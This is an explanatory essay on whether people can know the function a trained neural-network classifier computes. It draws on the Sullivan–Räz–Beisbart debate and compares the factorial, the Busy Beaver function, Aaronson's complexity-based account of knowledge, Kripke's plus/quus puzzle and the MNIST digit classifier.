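# Knowing a learned classifier function and knowing the factorial: the role of complexity

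## What it means to know a function, and where the comparison with the factorial comes from

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, one classifier might label a photograph of a mole "benign" or "malignant", and another might identify a handwritten digit as a number from 0 to 9. Many classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, often millions. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the program classifies most of a collection of examples correctly. The finished program computes a definite function, since it always gives the same answer for the same image, but the people who built it may have no way to specify that function except by listing the numbers.

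Scientists now use trained neural networks to predict disease and the weather, but philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists know the functions these networks compute. The answer affects what scientists can claim to have learned from using the networks. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), compared the unknown details of a neural network with those of a routine that computes the factorial, the product 1 × 2 × … × n for a whole number n. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart rejected the comparison in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022).

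### Function, algorithm, implementation

In set theory, a function is just a set of pairs. The instruction "add one" pairs 0 with 1, 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) compares this with the instruction "add two, then subtract one", which yields the same pairs. The two instructions give the same function if a function is a set of pairs, but arguably give different functions if a function is a rule for getting from input to output, because the steps differ. In the debate over neural networks, "function" normally means the pairs, and the step-by-step rule is called an algorithm.

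An implementation is a particular thing that carries out an algorithm, such as a line of Python, the circuitry of a pocket calculator, or a clerk with a pencil. Two programmers who write "add two, then subtract one" in different languages produce two implementations of one algorithm. For a neural network, the implementation is the network together with the values of all its adjustable numbers.

People know "add one" by a rule that gives the output for any input, not by having gone through all the pairs. But knowing a function involves more than having a rule, because someone could know both "add one" and "add two, then subtract one" without noticing that they always agree. Algebra shows that these two do, since (x + 2) − 1 = x + 1, but no method can decide for every pair of rules whether they give the same values. A person can therefore have a complete and exact rule and still be ignorant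 of a good deal about the function it computes, as the owner of a trained network is.

### How a network computes, and how training sets it

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called a bias, and applies a fixed function g to the total:

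y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b the bias and y the number that the unit passes on. A common choice for g leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −4 and bias 0.5 that receives the inputs 1 and 0.5 gets the total 2 − 2 + 0.5, so it passes on 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the total falls to −1.5 and the unit passes on 0. Without the bend in g, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, which can draw only very simple boundaries between classes. The last layer usually has one unit per class, and the network's answer is the class whose unit has the largest number.

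The weights and biases together are the parameters. Sullivan notes that a network with hundreds of layers can have hundreds of millions of connections with adjustable weights. The modeller chooses the number of layers, how many units each contains, which g to use and how to represent the input. The parameters usually start at random values, so an untrained network's answers are worthless.

In supervised training, the kind relevant here, someone has labelled each example with its correct class. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Backpropagation then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then goes on to the next batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and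 a training run may repeat this step millions of times. Afterwards the modeller tests the network on labelled examples not used in training. The procedure assumes that a model that fits a sufficiently large set of training examples well will also fit new ones. Sullivan calls this assumption the inductive learning hypothesis.

The target function is the one the classifier is meant to compute, such as the function that assigns the correct digit to every image. The learned function is the one the trained network actually computes, including its mistakes. It has a value for every possible input, even an image of pure static. Sullivan remarks in a note that the target is often an unattainable ideal, and that modellers settle for the closest approximation they can get.

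### The factorial routine in the climate model

Sullivan's paper is about what scientists can understand of the world through a model they do not fully understand. She attributes poor understanding of a phenomenon to link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Others commonly attribute it to the model's complexity and opacity. To defend her view, she has to show that not knowing how a model works internally can be harmless, and the factorial is her simplest case.

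Sullivan takes two short programs from a well-known programming textbook. The recursive one computes 7! as 7 times 6!, so it postpones multiplying by 7 until it has 6!, postpones multiplying by 6 until it has 5!, and so on down to 1, then carries out the postponed multiplications. The iterative one keeps a counter and a running product, which goes through 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and 720 before reaching 5,040. Both programs give the same answer, but the machine goes through different states to reach it. Sullivan says a programmer who needs to follow the state of the computation at every point has a reason to prefer the iterative version.

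A climate modeller whose simulation calls a factorial routine ordinarily does not need to know how the routine is implemented. The modeller may never have seen it and may not know which of the two programs it contains, but this does not weaken an explanation of why some climate pattern emerged. Sullivan calls this an implementation black box, meaning that some detail of how a model carries out its work is unknown or illegible to the person using it. Such black boxes can be nested. Someone who reads the iterative program can see the loop but not the multiplication routine that the loop calls, and software engineers rely on this nesting to divide their work.

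Sullivan uses "implementation" broadly, to cover the choice of algorithm as well as the code. She defended that usage in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, an answer to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, where she separates the goal of an algorithm from the way the algorithm reaches it. Her example is a routine that draws a subway map. The map has to show the right connections between stations, but how the program computes them makes no difference to that goal. The user has to know the goal but doesn't have to know how the program reaches it.

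The factorial routine is harmless because the modeller already knows what factorials are. As Sullivan herself points out, someone who had never heard of factorials would learn rather little from a box that computes them, seeing only that 3 goes in and 6 comes out, and that 7 goes in and 5,040 comes out. Opacity in this literature is relative to what a person knows. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* reproduces the definition given by Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose notion Sullivan adopts: a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

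This qualification matters because, if prior knowledge of the function makes the black box harmless, a user of a neural network needs comparable knowledge. Sullivan thinks the user has enough. The user knows how training works and how the network did on test data, and can get partial information from saliency maps, which highlight the regions of an image that most affected the answer. This is knowledge of where the function came from, how often it is right and what mattered in particular instances, whereas the climate modeller knows a definition of the factorial that fixes every value.

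Räz and Beisbart reply that nobody knows the target function the way people know the factorial, because no short description gives the right answer for every possible input, and people have labelled only a tiny share of the inputs. They argue that nobody knows the learned function in that way either, because it is extremely complex.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, do not accept that there is a gap here. They hold that experts do know how networks work, because people designed and built the mechanism, know what it is for, and know the function they want it to approximate. They add that unpredictability is not special to networks, since pendulums and databases also behave in ways that nobody can predict. The blogger kripken (2026) answered them with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system is for, the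 algorithm it follows, and its physical or code-level make-up. For networks, kripken accepts that experts know the first and third, but denies that they know the second. The example given is a bet on a game against an ordinary chess program. Knowing that the program plays chess, or having its code, does not help much until the bettor works out from the code that it looks only three moves ahead.

That is a good argument for studying algorithms, but it does not affect Sullivan's case, because her climate modeller also lacks the algorithm and is no worse off. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes transparency of the algorithm, of its realization in code, and of the way the code runs on particular hardware and data. These distinctions do not affect Sullivan's case either, since a modeller could lack all three kinds of transparency for the factorial routine and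 still know what a factorial is. Räz and Beisbart need the stronger claim that people do not know the function itself. Much also depends on what Guest and colleagues mean by knowing the function that a network is to approximate, since anyone can name "the correct digit for each image" as the target, but a rule that delivers that digit is much harder to find.

### Four questions to put to each case

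"Known as the factorial is known" bundles several things together. Four questions pull them apart. They are this report's own device, taken from neither side of the exchange, and every case from the factorial to large language models faces the same four:

1. Can someone state the rule briefly?
2. Can someone compute the value for a given input?
3. Can someone anticipate, or prove, how the function behaves on inputs that nobody has run?
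4. Is there an independent standard for which function it should be?

For "add one", the answer to each question is yes. We can state the rule in two words, any schoolchild can compute a value, and we can be certain that the output exceeds the input, even for numbers nobody has written down. A calculator that returned 5 for 3 would be wrong, because the rule determines the correct answer independently of the calculator.

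Other functions have a short rule or are easy to compute, but not both. Looking up a number in a telephone directory is trivial, but no short rule generates the entries, and memorising those from A to M does not help a reader predict those under N. In chess, "choose a move that secures the best result against perfect play" is a short, exact rule, given the laws of the game, but no machine can compute its value for an ordinary middle-game position because the possible continuations multiply too fast. A trained network resembles the directory in one respect, since anyone who has the parameters can get a value by running it.

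The question about a standard differs in kind from the rest because it concerns what would make an output wrong. The standard for the factorial is its definition, and for handwritten digits it is, more or less, the judgement of human readers. For a program that ranks photographs by beauty, the only standard may be its users' taste, and users disagree. Where they can, software engineers write the standard down as a specification, a topic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* lists separately from implementation and verification.

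### Three things called complexity

Räz and Beisbart attribute people's ignorance of the learned function to its complexity, but "complexity" has at least three meanings here, and a function can be more complex in one sense without being more complex in another.

The simplest measure of complexity is the number of parameters, but this describes the implementation and can mislead about the complexity of the function. If you add a thousand units to a network and set all their outgoing weights to zero, the network has many more parameters but computes the same function as before. A network with a million parameters, all set to zero, gives the same output for every input.

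The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of its shortest exact description in some fixed language. For a function, this is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every function. Finding a short program proves that the description length is small, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is large, since a short program may exist undiscovered.

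An exact description of a learned function is longer than the code a researcher writes to train the network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) contrasts the code for a network that can learn to recognise objects, which takes fewer than 100 lines, with the millions of weights that characterise the network after training. The authors conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them than through the properties that result. But the code alone does not determine the learned function, because running it on different images, or from different random starting values, produces a different function. An exact description based on the code would also have to include the training images and every random choice, which would make it very long.

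Computation time is the number of steps needed to compute a value or settle a question. The chess rule has a short description but an enormous computation time. For a network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, computing one value takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so a computer needs only a fraction of a second even when there are millions of weights. Answering a question about all inputs at once can take far longer. If a network has just 100 inputs, each either on or off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years. A proof can sometimes avoid checking every combination, as the line of algebra did for "add two, then subtract one", but how often that is possible for networks is an empirical question.

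Size is only one possible reason a network is hard to know. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, discusses five common properties of these networks and asks which are sufficient for which kinds of opacity. Description length most directly affects whether anyone can state the rule briefly, and computational cost most directly affects whether anyone can compute a value or prove something about inputs not yet run. Whether an independent standard of correctness exists does not depend on any of the three quantities. The program that ranks photographs by beauty could have five parameters and a one-line rule, and its users would still have no agreed way to check its rankings.

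## Two functions with short definitions: the factorial and the Busy Beaver

Räz and Beisbart use the factorial as their standard when they deny that anyone knows a neural network's function. The factorial's definition takes two lines, and mathematicians can prove things about factorials that are too large to write out, though some questions about the function are still open. The Busy Beaver function has a definition almost as short, but after sixty years mathematicians have established only five of its values.

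### What follows from the factorial's definition

Two clauses define the factorial:

1! = 1

n! = n × (n − 1)! for every whole number n greater than 1

The two clauses together fix exactly one value of n! for every n. The first clause fixes 1!. Whenever n! has a definite value, the second clause fixes (n + 1)! as n + 1 times that value, and a multiplication has only one answer. Since repeatedly adding 1, starting from 1, reaches every positive whole number, every n gets a value. This argument is a proof by induction. The first clause is essential, because without it the sequence 3, 6, 18, 72 would satisfy the definition too, as well as 1, 2, 6, 24.

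The recursive program described earlier follows the clauses directly. For n = 4 it unfolds the definition and then multiplies:

4! = 4 × 3! = 4 × (3 × 2!) = 4 × (3 × (2 × 1!)) = 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) = 4 × (3 × 2) = 4 × 6 = 24

The iterative program starts with a counter and a product both equal to 1. On each pass it multiplies the product by the counter, then adds 1 to the counter, and it stops once the counter exceeds n. For n = 4 it makes four passes:

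| Pass | Counter | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The table suggests that the product after k passes is k!, and induction proves it. After one pass the product is 1, which is 1!. If the product after k passes is k!, the next pass multiplies it by k + 1, which gives (k + 1)! by the definition. The iterative program stops after n passes, so it returns n!. The recursive program also returns n!, since it gives 1 for 1 and otherwise multiplies n by its result for n − 1. The two programs therefore agree on every input, including those nobody will ever try.

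We can also use the definition to prove facts about particular large values without computing them. For example, 100! ends in exactly 24 zeros. Each zero at the end of a number requires a factor of 10, which is 2 × 5. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, 20 are multiples of 5, and four of them (25, 50, 75 and 100) contain a second factor of 5, which makes 24 fives. The same count for 2 gives 50 + 25 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 97, so there are more than enough twos to pair with the fives. The same method shows that 1,000,000!, which has more than five million digits, ends in 249,998 zeros.

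Stirling's formula gives the approximate size of a factorial:

n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ, where e is about 2.718

The derivation of the formula starts with natural logarithms, which turn the product into the sum ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln n. This sum is close to the area under the curve ln x between 1 and n, which is n ln n − n + 1. If you estimate the area by cutting it into trapeziums one unit wide, the last term, ln n, counts only half, so ½ ln n must be added back. This makes ln(n!) roughly n ln n − n + ½ ln n plus a constant. The constant is ½ ln(2π), which follows from John Wallis's seventeenth-century infinite product for π, and undoing the logarithm gives the formula.

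For n = 10, the formula gives about 3,598,696, which is 0.83 per cent below the true value of 3,628,800. Mathematicians have proved that n! always exceeds the estimate, but by a factor smaller than e raised to the power 1/(12n). For n = 10 that factor is about 1.0084, so we can know that the estimate is within 1 per cent without calculating 10!. The formula also shows that 100! has 158 digits.

### What nobody has proved about the factorial

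Some questions about the factorial are just as easy to state but remain unsolved. Brocard's problem asks when n! + 1 is a perfect square. It is a square when n is 4, 5 or 7, since 4! + 1 = 25 = 5², 5! + 1 = 121 = 11² and 7! + 1 = 5,041 = 71². According to an American Mathematical Society blog post (AMS, 2013), these are the only known solutions, and Paul Erdős conjectured that there are no others.

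Researchers can check whether n! + 1 is a square for many values of n without writing out large factorials. Dividing a square by a prime can leave only about half of the possible remainders, so a number that leaves any other remainder is not a square. For example, 6! + 1 = 721 leaves 6 on division by 11, but squares leave only 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 or 9. A program can compute the remainder of n! from the remainder of (n − 1)!, so the numbers it handles stay small. In the *Brocard's problem* entry of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, Tim Peters reports testing every n up to 4 billion against 40 primes and finding only the solutions 4, 5 and 7. MathWorld lists a reported search up to 10¹⁵ with the same result.

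A rough estimate also suggests that there are no more solutions. Squares near n! lie about 2√(n!) apart, so even at n = 20 a number of that size has only about one chance in 3 billion of being a square, and the odds worsen rapidly as n grows. But n! + 1 is not a random number, and no search can check every n. AMS notes that even the weaker claim of finitely many solutions depends on another conjecture, known as abc. *The Brocard Problem* (2026), a June preprint, still treats the question as open.

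Another open question is how few arithmetic operations are needed to compute n!. Complexity theorists count the additions, subtractions and multiplications in a straight-line program, a list of such operations that starts from the numbers 1 and 2 and can reuse any intermediate result. Multiplying two million-digit numbers counts as one operation, just like multiplying 2 by 3. Computing 6! = 720 one factor at a time takes seven operations, because some of the factors must first be made by addition. A shorter program takes five: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 × 3 = 9, 9 × 9 = 81, 81 − 1 = 80 and 80 × 9 = 720. *The straight line complexity of small factorials and primorials* (2013) reports an exhaustive computer search for the shortest such programs.

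Computing n! for large n by multiplying one factor at a time takes a number of operations proportional to n. According to *Unconditional Subexponential Arithmetic Circuits for Positive Factorial Multiples* (Zhang, 2026), faster methods dating back to Volker Strassen need only about √n × (log n)². Nobody knows whether a fixed power of log n, or equivalently of the number of digits in n, would be enough. If n has 100 digits, the simple method needs around 10¹⁰⁰ operations and the faster ones more than 10⁵⁰, while a method that needed only the cube of the number of digits would take a million. Computing n! takes at least about log n operations, because one multiplication can at most double the number of digits.

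A fast way to compute factorials would also give a fast way to factor integers. To look for a prime factor of N, we can choose a number k and run the short program for k!, keeping only the remainder on division by N at each step. We then compute the greatest common divisor of the result and N, which is quick. This divisor is larger than 1 exactly when N has a prime factor no bigger than k. For N = 91, the remainder of 6! is 83, which shares no prime factor with 91, but the remainder of 7! is 35, which shares the factor 7. Repeatedly halving the range of possible k finds the smallest prime factor in about as many rounds as N has binary digits.

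*Algebraic Hardness versus Randomness in Low Characteristic* (2020) credits Blum, Cucker, Shub and Smale with an argument that if factorials were easy to compute, there would be small circuits for factoring. Such circuits might exist even if nobody had a fast way to find them. Still, much of the cryptography on the internet relies on factoring being hard, and decades of failure to find a fast factoring method are indirect evidence that factorials are hard to compute.

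Michael Shub and Steve Smale considered a stronger hypothesis, that every nonzero multiple of n! takes more operations to compute than any fixed power of log n. They proved that if it is true, then P ≠ NP for machines that calculate with complex numbers, which means that no such machine can efficiently decide whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution. *Semi-Algebraic Proofs, IPS Lower Bounds and the τ-Conjecture* (2019) lists the hypothesis as open.

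Zhang's preprint, which he wrote with help from AI models, does not settle it either. It gives a proof that some multiple of n! can be computed in fewer than n^0.01 arithmetic operations once n is large enough, and that the same holds for any other fixed positive power of n. *Square-root logarithmic bounds for the arithmetic complexity of factorial multiples* (Zhang, 2026), a follow-up, improves the bound under an assumption about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Both results are about multiples of n!, and the best known method for n! itself is still the one whose number of operations grows with √n.

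If the factorial is the standard, it is unfair to require people to answer every question about a learned function, since these gaps show that they cannot do so for the factorial. For the factorial, they have a rule that determines every value, a practical way to compute values of moderate size, and proofs that each cover infinitely many inputs.

### The Busy Beaver function

The Busy Beaver function is defined using Turing machines, which are idealised computers. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into cells and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table lists what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, depending on the current state and the symbol being read. If the table has no entry for that pair, the machine halts.

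Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver function in 1962, using Turing machines with two symbols, 0 and 1, and a tape that starts with 0 in every cell. Some of these machines halt and others run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes, counting the halting step. There are finitely many n-state machines, so S(n) is a definite number for every n.

The first value is easy to prove. With a single state, a machine that has no entry for reading 0 halts at step 1. Any other one-state machine writes a symbol, moves to a fresh cell containing 0 and does the same again forever. So S(1) = 1. With two states there are already 6,561 possible tables. The longest-running machine that halts has these entries:

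- State A, reading 0: write 1, move right, enter B.
- State A, reading 1: write 1, move left, enter B.
- State B, reading 0: write 1, move left, enter A.
- State B, reading 1: no entry.

It halts at step 6, leaving four 1s on the tape. The values then grow quickly:

| n | n! | S(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 107 |
| 5 | 120 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | 720 | unknown |

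In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but another halting machine might have run longer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that none does, which an online collaboration completed in 2024. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables. The collaboration cut these to 181,385,789 by ignoring table entries that a machine never reaches and counting machines that differ only in the names of their states as one. Programs called deciders then settled most of the cases, usually by finding a set of configurations that the machine can never leave and that contains no halting configuration.

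The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop, so simulation could not have revealed the loop. The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. A reader who trusts Coq needs to inspect only the 121 lines that state the theorem and its definitions. People therefore know S(5), although no one has read the proof case by case. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's newsletter, reports that a leading conference on the theory of computing accepted the paper.

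Past experts were too pessimistic about this work. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case hopeless for the time being, and in 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved that case, predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues now predict that nobody will ever prove S(6), but they have a more specific reason, a six-state machine they call Antihydra. Its behavior depends on a sequence that starts with 8. Each even number is multiplied by 3/2, and each odd number is multiplied by 3, reduced by 1 and then halved, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts only if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A probabilistic estimate makes this almost inconceivably unlikely, but nobody knows how to prove it impossible. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously difficult.

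On 30 October 2026 the collaboration's list of undecided six-state machines had 1,303 entries, or 608 after grouping equivalent machines, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt was found in June 2025. Its number of steps exceeds a tower of powers of ten whose height is a second such tower, whose height is a third tower about eight tens high. Nobody could physically write such a number in standard notation (Quanta Magazine, *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math*, 2025).

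No program can compute S(n) for every n. Suppose one could. Then for any n, there would be a Turing machine that writes n marks on the tape, doubles them, computes S(2n), and counts down from the result to zero before halting. Writing the marks takes n states, and the rest takes a fixed number of states, d, that doesn't depend on n. If n is larger than d, the machine has fewer than 2n states. But it runs for more than S(2n) steps and then halts, which contradicts the definition of S(2n) as the longest such run.

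This result is about the whole function, since a one-line program can print the single value 47,176,870. Single values can still be impossible to prove. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZF, contradict each other. A proof of the value of S(748) would settle whether this machine halts. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot establish S(748) if ZF is consistent.

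The Busy Beaver function therefore has a short rule and a fully independent standard of correctness, but we know almost none of its values. Anyone who treats understanding as compression has to say which questions the compressed description should let people answer. The idea that understanding is compression comes up again with large language models.

### A known prime and an unknown one

Unlike the Busy Beaver function, any classifier for images of a fixed size is computable, because there are finitely many such images and a table could list the output for each one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point about conversation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. If people judge whether someone is conscious after exchanging at most 10²⁰ bits, then a finite table of every possible exchange could pass for a person. The table would not fit in the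 observable universe, and Aaronson concludes that the serious questions are about the resources a computation needs.

His example of a "known" number is therefore a closer comparison than the Busy Beaver. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. Call it p, and let q be the first prime larger than p. This description of q is short and fits exactly one number. A program that tested the numbers after p in turn would eventually find q, since a theorem guarantees a prime between p and 2p. If q counted as known, anyone could break the record for the largest known prime by describing the next one.

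Aaronson suggests that the difference lies in how much computation is needed. An algorithm can produce the digits of 2^k − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. No known algorithm provably finds the next prime after 2^k − 1 in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits. For small numbers the search is easy. After 127, which is 2⁷ − 1, it rules out 128, 129 and 130 and stops at 131. But near p, primes are about 30 million apart on average, and no known proof rules out a much wider gap.

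The factorial does well by this measure. Computing 1,000! takes fewer than a thousand multiplications, and the work grows at a reasonable rate as the answer gets longer. When n has 100 digits, n! has too many digits for anyone to write out. The same is true of 2 raised to a large enough power, and Aaronson sees no reason to call such a power unknown.

Aaronson notes that if mathematicians proved Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between primes, expressions such as "the first prime larger than p" would come to define known primes. The criterion thus has the odd consequence that a theorem about gaps could make a prime known without anyone learning a new digit of it. This is easier to accept if "known" means that people have a method they can trust, which is close to the general account of knowledge Aaronson goes on to propose.

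### Knowing a method and deriving each output

Many formal theories of knowledge imply that a person who knows some facts also knows all their logical consequences, so anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. Aaronson uses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to show how far this is from ordinary knowledge. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by computing 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer contains the same information.

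Aaronson proposes that much of what people call knowledge is having an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Someone can have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring, which explains how they can know a product but not its factors. Similarly, people have a good method for factorial questions like "What is 20!?" but no fast method for "What remainder does k! leave on division by N?" when k and N have hundreds of digits. A fast method for the second question would also let them factor large numbers.

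Aaronson usually distinguishes computations whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the problem's size from those whose number of steps grows exponentially. A classifier for images of one size is a single finite problem, so applying the proposal to it requires counting actual steps, or asking how their number would grow if the images had more pixels. It also requires specifying which questions matter, since labelling a given image can take far fewer steps than finding one that the network mislabels.

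Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, start from a theorem of Gödel's that a machine computes the value b for the input a exactly when a formal system of arithmetic can derive a statement that b is the value for a. For example, a derivation of 3! = 6 runs from the definition through 3 × 2! and 3 × 2 × 1! to 3 × 2 × 1. Following remarks by Gödel and Solomon Feferman about pure mathematics, Kim and Kang read "derivable" as "knowable" and conclude that a machine knows a function when it derives each of the function's outputs.

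This account sets no time limit. A machine that searched for the next prime would eventually derive it, so it would count as knowing the next-prime function, even if each answer took centuries. On Aaronson's account, nobody knows q. The two accounts agree on the Busy Beaver, because no machine derives all of its values.

Deriving outputs one by one also leaves out much of what people know about the factorial. A calculator can compute 2!, 3!, 4! and so on without ever deriving that n! is even for every n greater than 1, because that requires a proof about all n.

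Kim and Kang add a further condition for functions whose values depend on the world, such as the probability that an image shows a tumour. A derivation counts as "proper" only if it relies on axioms, definitions and the recorded data, and not on a global assumption, such as that the examples are independent draws from a single fixed distribution. They argue that this assumption presupposes the structure that the machine is supposed to learn. Most of the standard theory of machine learning depends on some such assumption, so by their criterion it cannot show that a machine has learned a true probability.

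The condition affects the target function and the learned function differently. A trained network's parameters fix every output of its learned function, so running the network amounts to deriving the outputs from the parameters. The machine would therefore count as knowing its own learned function. This conclusion is too weak to answer Räz and Beisbart, who ask what people know. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator would know the factorial even if its owner had never heard of factorials.

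### Plus, quus and the cases nobody has computed

Any machine or person has computed only finitely many values of the factorial, and infinitely many functions agree with all of them. Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this kind of fact in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57. The obvious answer is 125. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer consistent with past usage is 5. The person's earlier sums all fit both operations, so the sceptic asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus.

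Someone who learned the factorial from its two clauses, and not from a list of values, still cannot satisfy the sceptic by pointing to that definition. The clauses use multiplication, and the sceptic can ask whether "times" meant multiplication or some operation that differs from it for large numbers. If the sceptic's argument works, it works against the factorial as much as against any network, so it cannot show that people know one and not the other.

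Its starting point is much less controversial and applies directly to machine learning. A set of labelled training images is a finite list of cases, and a great many functions fit the whole list but give different outputs for new images. Something besides the list must therefore determine which of these functions a trained network computes, such as the network's design, its starting values and the training procedure.

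A leading reply to Kripke is that the person meant plus because they were already disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57. Kripke objected that people have only finitely many dispositions, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. Simon Blackburn answered that even a fragile glass is disposed to break at any of infinitely many times and places. Kripke's other objection, that people are also disposed to make mistakes such as forgetting to carry a digit, is harder to meet. If what someone means is just whatever they would answer, those answers cannot be mistakes.

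A simple program shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. Suppose a programmer writes the iterative factorial program but stores the product in 32 binary digits, which can hold numbers only up to 4,294,967,295. The program gives correct values up to 12! = 479,001,600. For 13 it returns 1,932,053,504, because the true value, 6,227,020,800, needs 33 binary digits and the computer drops the first. The program's dispositions determine exactly which function it computes, as a network's parameters determine its learned function. But they give no reason to call the answer for 13 wrong. It is wrong because it doesn't match the definition of the factorial, which the programmer was trying to follow.

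## A classifier of handwritten digits

Räz and Beisbart's example is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s to test classifiers. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and has a label from 0 to 9. Researchers train a network on 60,000 images and test it on the other 10,000. Good networks get more than 99 per cent of the test images right.

Räz and Beisbart use MNIST to argue that people don't know the target function (the right digit for every image) or the learned function (whatever digit the network gives for each image) in the way they know the factorial.

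### The target function

Räz and Beisbart allow only black or white pixels to keep the counting simple. An image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. (The real MNIST images use 256 shades of grey, which would give about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images.) Labels exist for 70,000 images. Nobody could label the rest by hand, and no short description determines the correct labels the way the factorial's definition determines its values.

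Almost all of these images look like static. Räz and Beisbart concede in a footnote that images of digits are a tiny subset, but they think this subset is still much too large to label and probably very hard to describe. They are right about the size. There are about 2.3 × 10²² ways to change exactly ten pixels of one clear 7, and most of them leave a readable 7, because ten scattered specks rarely hide a figure made of about a hundred pixels. A person labelling one image per second would finish all of MNIST in under 20 hours, but would need about 50,000 times the age of the universe to label the variants of this single 7.

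The same example also shows that people know more about the target function than a list of labels. They know that nearly all the variants show a 7 without going through them, and that moving a digit one pixel to the left doesn't turn it into a different digit. They can therefore anticipate some of the function's behaviour on images that nobody has drawn. Anyone who can read numerals can also find the function's value for a particular image in under a second. But people don't have a rule that they could write down and give to someone who had never seen a numeral.

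A programmer trying to write a rule for recognizing handwritten digits might begin by counting closed loops: an 8 has two, a 0, 6 or 9 has one, and the other digits have none. But many people close the top of their 4s, and some put a loop at the foot of a 2. A gap of even one pixel in the outline of a 0 leaves it with no closed loop. If the program ignores small gaps, it will close some of the open 4s and confuse them with 9s. Each repair adds another clause to the rule, and the clauses start to interfere with each other.

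Nobody has proved that a short rule for classifying handwritten digits is impossible. There are 10 to the power 2⁷⁸⁴ ways of assigning digits to all the 784-pixel black-and-white images, and far fewer short programs, so almost all of these assignments have no short description. But the target function is not a random choice among them, since images that differ by a pixel or two nearly always show the same digit. It can even be described in one line, as the digit that a competent reader would see. Unlike the factorial's definition, though, this description gives no way to work out a value without asking such a reader.

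Sullivan's climate modeller knows what factorials are, just as the user of a digit classifier knows what digits are. The two users differ more in what they can know about whether their program is correct, and Sullivan could use this difference in her argument. A proof by induction shows that the factorial routine returns n! for every n. A test score of 99 per cent is evidence only that the network's labels usually match those of human readers on images like the ones in the test set.

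### Whether every image has a correct answer

Räz and Beisbart assume, for the sake of argument, that people agree about which digit each image shows. This is nearly true of MNIST. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used a trained model to pick out 100 MNIST test images whose labels looked doubtful, then asked people to judge them. The reviewers confirmed 15 errors, or 0.15 per cent of the test set. But the best published classifiers get only about 20 test images wrong, so at that level a researcher can no longer tell a better classifier from one that happens to match the faulty labels.

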